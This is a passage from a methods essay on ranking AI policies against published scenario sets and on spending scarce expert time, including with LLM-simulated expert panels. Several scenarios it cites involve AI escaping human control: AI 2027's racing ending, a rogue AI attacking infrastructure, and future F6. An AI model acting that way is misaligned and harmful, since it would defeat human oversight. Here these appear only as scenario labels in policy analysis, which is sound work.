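GO-Science excluded UK government intervention from its scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. If a scenario already included a UK licensing law, officials could not use it to compare having the law with not having it. GO-Science admits that a government doing nothing before 2030 is implausible, but the assumption is useful for comparing policies.

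The rule is hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, GO-Science assumes that allies, including the Five Eyes countries, have set shared safety standards for the most capable AI. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so it presumably helped set them. A proposal for the UK to negotiate such standards would therefore achieve little in this scenario.

CFG instead made an international safety agreement one of its nine parameters. At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, would have to accept binding limits on developing AI above some threshold. Officials can use scenarios with such an agreement to see how other policies would work once it existed, but these scenarios are a poor test of the agreement itself. For example, the treaty introduced earlier scored 10 in F4, against 6 for licensing. If F4 already included the treaty, proposing it would add nothing, and its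 four-point advantage would disappear.

Whether an agreement should be part of a scenario depends on who is using the scenario. A hospital can treat an agreement as an outside event, but the EU can't, because under CFG's definition there is no agreement unless the EU joins.

GO-Science asks users to consider whether their proposal would make some scenarios more likely. A comparison that gives each scenario the same weight under every policy leaves out any such effect.

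### RAND, AI 2027 and the OECD

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) presents eight possible outcomes of AGI. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI, and US rivals, especially China, gain power. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the US moves ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

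RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) examines the effect of AGI on geopolitics and the world order, and its scenarios suit that subject. Because they differ in which countries gain power, they should show differences between policies on alliances or export controls, but they may be less useful for comparing two ways of protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. "The Corked Bottle" already includes a halt to AGI development, so a policy proposing one would change little in that scenario.

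*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, follows one course of events in detail and then splits into two endings. The leading US developer loses control of its AI in the ending where it keeps racing, and keeps control in the ending where it slows down. The endings differ because people make different choices, so they show what the writers expect those choices to cause. An analyst who averaged a proposed slowdown's score across both endings would be treating the policy's result as a matter of luck.

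*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents the OECD's most recent set, which has four scenarios and is offered as a baseline for studying how AI might develop and what effects it might have. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios range from stalled to accelerated progress and draw on expert insights and a trial set of AI capability indicators.

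A set organised by the pace of progress still needs someone to decide what else happens at each pace. The licensing example has two futures for each of three speeds, and a team could keep either one:

| Futures kept | L | R | O | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F3, F5: little misuse, society adapts, AI controlled | 5.0 | 5.33 | 7.33 | O, R, L |
| F2, F4, F6: open models misused, power concentrated, control lost | 6.0 | 4.67 | 2.33 | L, R, O |

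Both sets cover slow, steady and fast progress, but the policies rank in opposite orders under the two sets. The details a department adds to the OECD's scenarios could therefore determine the ranking.

Agreement between the published sets is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that had never met, because many of the same people worked on them. Convergence Analysis, a research group with its own scenario programme, founded a network in which researchers regularly criticise one another's scenarios, and CFG took part. Members of Convergence Analysis and the AI Futures Project reviewed CFG's drafts, and CFG used projections of computing power from *AI 2027*. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, also advised on the CFG set and the 2026 UK set. This exchange probably improved each set.

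### The missing test of rankings

No one appears to have tested whether policies rank in the same order under a published set of AI scenarios as they would under a fuller set. The closest work is a pilot study in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which compared capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as shutting down a dangerous system or coordinating with other countries.

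The researchers collected 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentrated power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type of threat, they chose three yes-or-no factors and looked for a scenario that matched each combination. When several matched, they took the most severe. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list, and at most two people rated each one.

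They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only scenarios in which a capability could decisively change the outcome. Containing AI systems already in use met that standard in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilising institutions met it in 4%.

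This tests the rule rather than the choice of scenarios, because all five rankings use the same collection. The researchers also ranked the capabilities within each type of threat, but they didn't check whether a smaller selection from the whole collection would keep the overall order. Another team could check this by dropping scenarios and recalculating the ranking from the researchers' ratings. The result would be only a first indication, because so few people did the rating.

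Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when scenarios have no explicit weights, the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting. They cite the 15 scenarios that the US government used to draw up its list of emergency capabilities. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards capabilities for dealing with terrorist attacks.

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) scored 15 scenarios on eight criteria, including plausibility, distinctiveness and relevance to higher education. Each scenario needed at least 12 out of 16 points, and all scored 15 or 16. None of the criteria measured whether a scenario changed how policies compared with one another.

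The purposes of the sets help explain the lack of a ranking test. GO-Science recommends using its scenarios to work backwards from a desired future to the steps that would lead there, to find out where a policy fails and how to adapt it, and to test plans against unexpected shocks. It did not try to estimate how likely each scenario is. CFG wanted to help policymakers find policies that hold up across different futures. A scenario that exposes a weakness in a plan is useful for these purposes even if it would distort an average.

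But users can still end up ranking policies indirectly. GO-Science suggests that they might prioritize actions that are common to more than one scenario, which amounts to counting the scenarios where an action helps. Suppose a policy in the licensing example counts as helpful wherever it scores at least 5. Resilience then helps in five of the six futures, licensing in four and open access in three. Without the two benign futures, F1 and F3, licensing helps in all four remaining futures, resilience in three and open access in one, so the government's first choice changes from resilience to licensing.

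## Spending limited expert time

RAND has published some of the few figures on how much time it takes to study an AI scenario closely. Its researchers run crisis exercises in which officials and analysts advise an imaginary US president. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, reports that 52 runs of nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 per run and 156 per scenario.

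In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They ran this scenario, in which AI agents attack infrastructure, four times with 50 people in total, or about 100 player hours. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026) that a scenario about an AI-generated virus took ten runs and 119 people, or about 240 player hours. These totals exclude the time of the facilitators, notetakers and analysts.

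At 100 player hours per future, studying 32 futures would take 3,200 hours, much of it from people with little time to spare. Three similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France each needed 15 to 20 senior officials, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

Even this effort doesn't rank policies. Smith and colleagues looked for the questions, capabilities and plans that mattered in the crisis, and they leave judging the best policies to a later analysis of many more runs. But their findings would help someone filling in a score table. The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. When they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further moves around Taiwan, but when they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.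 An analyst who scored "large cyberattack" as one future would be averaging two cases that call for opposite policies.

### What detail buys

Writing out a scenario in detail can also expose a gap in a policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by writing a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better and asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is following their incentives.

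In an example from its own work, the group was writing a story in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that can outperform the best human programmers. The writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed which policies they consider urgent now.

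A gap like this can change a ranking. The treaty's mean score was 5.67 and licensing's was 5.5, a difference of one point in total across the six futures. If fast progress left no time to build verification tools, and the treaty's score in F5 fell from 10 to 8, its mean would drop to 5.33 and licensing would lead. A treaty combined with an early verification programme is a different policy, so it needs its own row in the table.

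The AI Futures Project treats success in one plausible story as a minimum standard for a policy, since the same policy may fail in others. A story also follows a single path and doesn't show which of its details the argument depends on. Detailed study is therefore most useful for correcting scores, and analysts still need a way to choose which futures to study.

### Letting results guide the search

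Analysts can choose futures in stages. *An active learning approach for identifying the smallest subset of informative scenarios* (Giudici, Castelletti and colleagues, 2020) presents ROSS (Robust Optimal Scenario Selection), a method that uses the results from some sets of futures to decide where to look for better sets.

The analyst first fixes how many futures to keep, usually one or two. ROSS draws 100 sets of that size from the whole range of futures. For each set, it finds the best plan and compares that plan's robustness on the set with its robustness on all the futures. It keeps the ten sets with the smallest differences, concentrates its next draws around them, and repeats. It stops when about 90% of the draws show no difference. If that doesn't happen within 20 rounds, the analyst allows more futures and starts again.

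*Optimal Design of Off-Grid Water-Energy Systems in Small Mediterranean Islands* (Giudici, 2019) describes the test case in full. The task was to choose how much solar capacity and how many wind turbines to install alongside the diesel generators on Ustica, a small Italian island. There were 400 possible designs and 3,125 climate futures, so testing every design in every future would take 1.25 million simulations.

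| Scoring rule | Futures kept | Simulations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1 | 200,000 | 84% |
| Worst case | 1 | 280,000 | 78% |
| Mean | 2 | 720,000 | 42% |
| Weighted mix of best and worst case | 2 | 880,000 | 30% |
| Mean combined with variance | 2 | 960,000 | 23% |

(Giudici gives the reduction for the mean as 55%, but the number of simulations implies 42%.)

One or two futures were enough partly because the problem was simple. Average wind speed ranged from 3.4 to 7 metres per second and largely determined the cost, while sunshine hardly varied. For the worst-case rule, ROSS selected futures with little wind and little sun, which an engineer might have guessed. AI policy is unlikely to have a single factor that dominates as wind speed did here.

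The savings also leave out the simulations ROSS needs to check each plan it finds against all 3,125 futures. These checks add few simulations if the same few plans keep winning and the computer stores their results. But under the worst-case rule ROSS made 700 such checks, and running each one from scratch would take about 2.2 million simulations, more than testing everything.

Under the worst-case rule, a plan that passes the check is certain to be the best. Dropping futures can only make worst cases look milder, so if the winning plan's worst case is the same on the full set, no other plan can beat it there. Under the mean rule, a plan can pass the check without being the best. Suppose plan A averages 6 across all futures and plan B averages 5, but in the one future kept, A scores 4 and B scores 5. B wins in that future, and it passes the check because its score there equals its full-set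 mean, but A is the better plan across all futures.

A panel of experts can't check every plan in every future, because that is the work it is trying to avoid. It can still copy the general approach by using rough scores for all the combinations instead, then using the results of each careful study to choose the next one.

### One damaging future for each rival

A finding from simulation research shows how much work the worst-case rule can save. It comes from ranking and selection, the study of how to find the best of several options when each trial gives a noisy result. In *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection*, Li, Wan and Hong (2025) look for the option with the best worst case when performance also depends on which of several sets of assumptions is true.

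The leader and its rivals need different amounts of study. In the licensing example, licensing never scores below 3, and establishing this takes its scores in all six futures. But a single score of 1 in F6 is enough to put resilience behind, and a single 0 is enough for open access. This makes 8 cells out of 18. With k policies and m futures, the number is

m + (k − 1).

For 6 policies and 32 futures, that is 37 cells out of 192.

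Li and colleagues prove that any procedure certain to find the best policy, given enough trials, must keep retesting at least this many cells. They also give a simple procedure that meets this minimum. It tries every cell once. Then, in each round, it retests the current leader in every future, and each rival only in the future where that rival currently looks worst. Retesting the leader everywhere will eventually reveal its weakness if it leads only because of lucky results, and retesting each rival's worst result will correct an unlucky one that has put the best policy behind. The chance of choosing the wrong policy falls exponentially as the number of trials grows.

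A rival policy's score in one future can be enough to rule it out, even if it scores lower in another. If resilience also scored 2 in F5, that score alone would put it behind licensing, and nobody would need to know that it scores 1 in F6.

These results are less useful to a government than they first appear. The figure of 37 cells applies only after very many trials. Nobody knows in advance which 37 they will be, and finding them starts with a trial of all 192. The proofs also assume that trials are independent and that their average approaches the true value, but the same experts, asked again, mostly give the same opinion.

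The saving also nearly disappears if the government needs the full order. To show that the second policy's worst case is better than the third's, the analyst has to examine the second policy in every future too, and the same applies to each policy down the list except the last, which can be placed with one score. Ranking all six policies would therefore mean examining 5 × 32 + 1 = 161 cells. Under the mean rule, every cell affects the result, so the analyst can skip a cell only if its score is already accurate enough.

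### A procedure for the licensing example

Under the mean rule, analysts can still save time by studying only the futures where better scores could change the order. They begin by scoring every cell roughly and recording how far each score might be wrong. If e(p, f) is the plausible error in policy p's score in future f, and w(f) is the future's weight, then rescoring that future can change the gap between policies p and q by at most

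w(f) × [e(p, f) + e(q, f)].

With equal weights, total points are easier to use than means, which are the totals divided by six. Licensing has 33 points, resilience 30 and open access 29. A one-point error in a single cell would therefore be enough to tie resilience with open access, while tying licensing with resilience would take three points of error.

Suppose the analysts are fairly sure of their scores for the quiet futures but unsure of their scores for F6, where people lose control of AI. The table shows how far they think rescoring each future could move each gap.

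| Gap | Lead in points | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L minus R | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| L minus O | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R minus O | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

F6 is the only future that could by itself put resilience ahead of licensing, so the panel studies it first. If the panel raises licensing's score there from 7 to 8 and leaves the other scores unchanged, licensing's lead over resilience grows to 4 points, and no single future can then reverse it.

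The panel next studies F2, the future in which people misuse open models, because it could still change the gap between resilience and open access by 3 points. The panel gives resilience a 7 instead of an 8. The totals are now 34 for licensing and 29 each for resilience and open access.

The panel can stop here. If careful study leaves each gap in F2 and F6 uncertain by 1 point, then for licensing even to tie with the others, the errors in at least three futures would all have to be as large as possible and in the same direction. Resilience and open access are tied, and more work of the same kind probably won't separate them, because even careful scores leave a point of doubt in every future. The panel should report the tie and let the government choose between them on other grounds, such as cost.

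This required careful scoring of only 6 cells instead of 18. At RAND's rate of about 100 player hours per future, it would save about 400 hours.

The stopping rule depends on accurate error estimates. If the analysts are wrong about F4 by 6 points when they allowed for 2, the procedure will never lead them to check it. As a safeguard, the panel can study an extra future chosen at random. If its scores change by more than the analysts allowed for, they should widen all their error estimates and start again.

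### Finding questions worth asking

Once the panel has chosen a future, it has to decide what to ask about it. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative questions. They spent about an hour interviewing each of 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). The interviewees estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change their estimates. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

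Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would shift their forecast. The value of information combines the two, so an event that would greatly change a forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But even the most informative of the 75 questions, whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffective, would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty.

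The factor of nine is a rough estimate because it comes from eight forecasters, who sometimes spent a minute or less on a question. The method also takes a lot of labour, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest developing only one or two questions per interview in future.

The answer to a question can change beliefs without changing a decision. Licensing ranks first whenever F6's weight is above about 9%, so a discovery that lowered the weight from 12% to 6% would change the government's choice, but one that raised it from 25% to 50% would not. A panel that wants to rank policies should therefore ask what could move its beliefs across such a threshold.

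Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute asked about policies more directly. They described four possible states of the world in 2030, then used the judgements of professional forecasters and subject experts to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

### Errors that more experts won't fix

The worked procedure assumes that errors in different futures are independent. Suppose instead that the whole panel overestimates how well governments can enforce a licensing law, and so scores licensing one point too high in every future. Licensing's true total is then 28 rather than 34, and it ranks last.

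A larger panel helps little if its members share the same assumptions. When the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 24 is worth fewer than two. Errors common to all the policies cancel out, so the panel most needs members who disagree about the policies themselves. Asking opponents of the leading policy to score it separately would be a cheap test.

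The AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario in detail can also lead people to overestimate its likelihood, because it becomes easier to imagine than the scenarios they haven't written. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. The procedure above has the panel study F2 and F6, two of the most alarming futures, so the panel may then give them too much weight. Overweighting F6 could change which policy ranks first. The panel should therefore fix the weights before anyone starts writing, and change them afterwards only for a reason it can state.

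Averaging experts' scores can hide a disagreement that affects how the policies rank. Suppose half the panel gives licensing a 10 in F6, because they think it would keep the most dangerous systems away from careless people, and the other half gives it a 4. The average is 7, the same as if everyone had given it a 7. But using the first group's scores, licensing has a mean score one point higher than resilience, while using the second group's, the two policies tie. Reporting each group's ranking separately would show the government what the dispute is about.

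Experts often divide into camps over AI risk. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that their superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts, most of whom were more worried about AI, also put weight on whether researchers align it with human aims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed about the danger.

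### Language models as first-pass scorers

Language models could produce the rough scores far more cheaply than people. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and the experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same task to panels of five simulated experts, each a language model playing a role such as malware analyst or compliance officer.

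The researchers first asked the panels to predict how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, where the answers are known. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. But when they withheld the names of the agents and the tests, the panels' predictions were worse than useless on two of the three benchmarks. The predictions had depended on information about existing systems, and nobody has such information about the AI of F5 or F6.

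The comparison with human experts was also partly encouraging. Two human panels' estimates of how much AI would help someone develop malware differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of one of them, and Opus 4.1's within 13. The models' estimates were close to the humans' near known baselines but diverged from them on distant projections. One model's central estimate of how much melting ice sheets would contribute to sea levels in 2300, under strong warming, was 2.6 times the other's.

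Shared errors are a serious problem in simulated panels. In a study of ransomware, one model playing different roles gave answers only 2.4 points apart, and this gap shrank to 0.5 after one round of feedback. Different models playing the same role gave answers 4.8 points apart, and feedback hardly changed that. To gauge uncertainty, an analyst should therefore compare different models' first answers and ignore apparent agreement among five roles played by one model. The simulated experts' own ranges are no substitute, since they contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

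Models can also share a bias. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human respondents and found that the models together rated cybersecurity risks systematically lower than people did, with the largest gap between the models and senior staff and specialists. Consistently underrating danger might not change how policies rank, but in F6 it would probably make resilience and open access look better than they should, more so than other policies, because danger there would hurt their results most.

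Simulated panels may be more useful for testing the questions. In the ransomware study, the briefing listed the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average payment, $550,000. When asked about the payment, most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, which is the average over all attacks. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A panel scoring AI policies could similarly misunderstand whether a score measures how good the outcome is or how useful the policy was, and discovering this before the experts arrive would save their time.

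Researchers are divided on how far to trust simulated experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses them alongside human experts, and asks the humans for a range as well as a best guess to reduce overconfidence. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants worried that simulated elicitation is new and lacks validation, but interest in testing it was strong because experts are scarce and few understand both AI and the fields it might disrupt. Human panels disagree too much to provide a firm standard for testing the models.

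Lorenz and Fritz tested estimates of single quantities, not comparisons between policies. Before using a model's scores to decide which futures to study, a panel should rescore a random sample of cells itself and check whether the gaps between policies match the model's. A model can rank policies correctly even when all its scores are wrong, and small errors in the scores can be enough to change the ranking.
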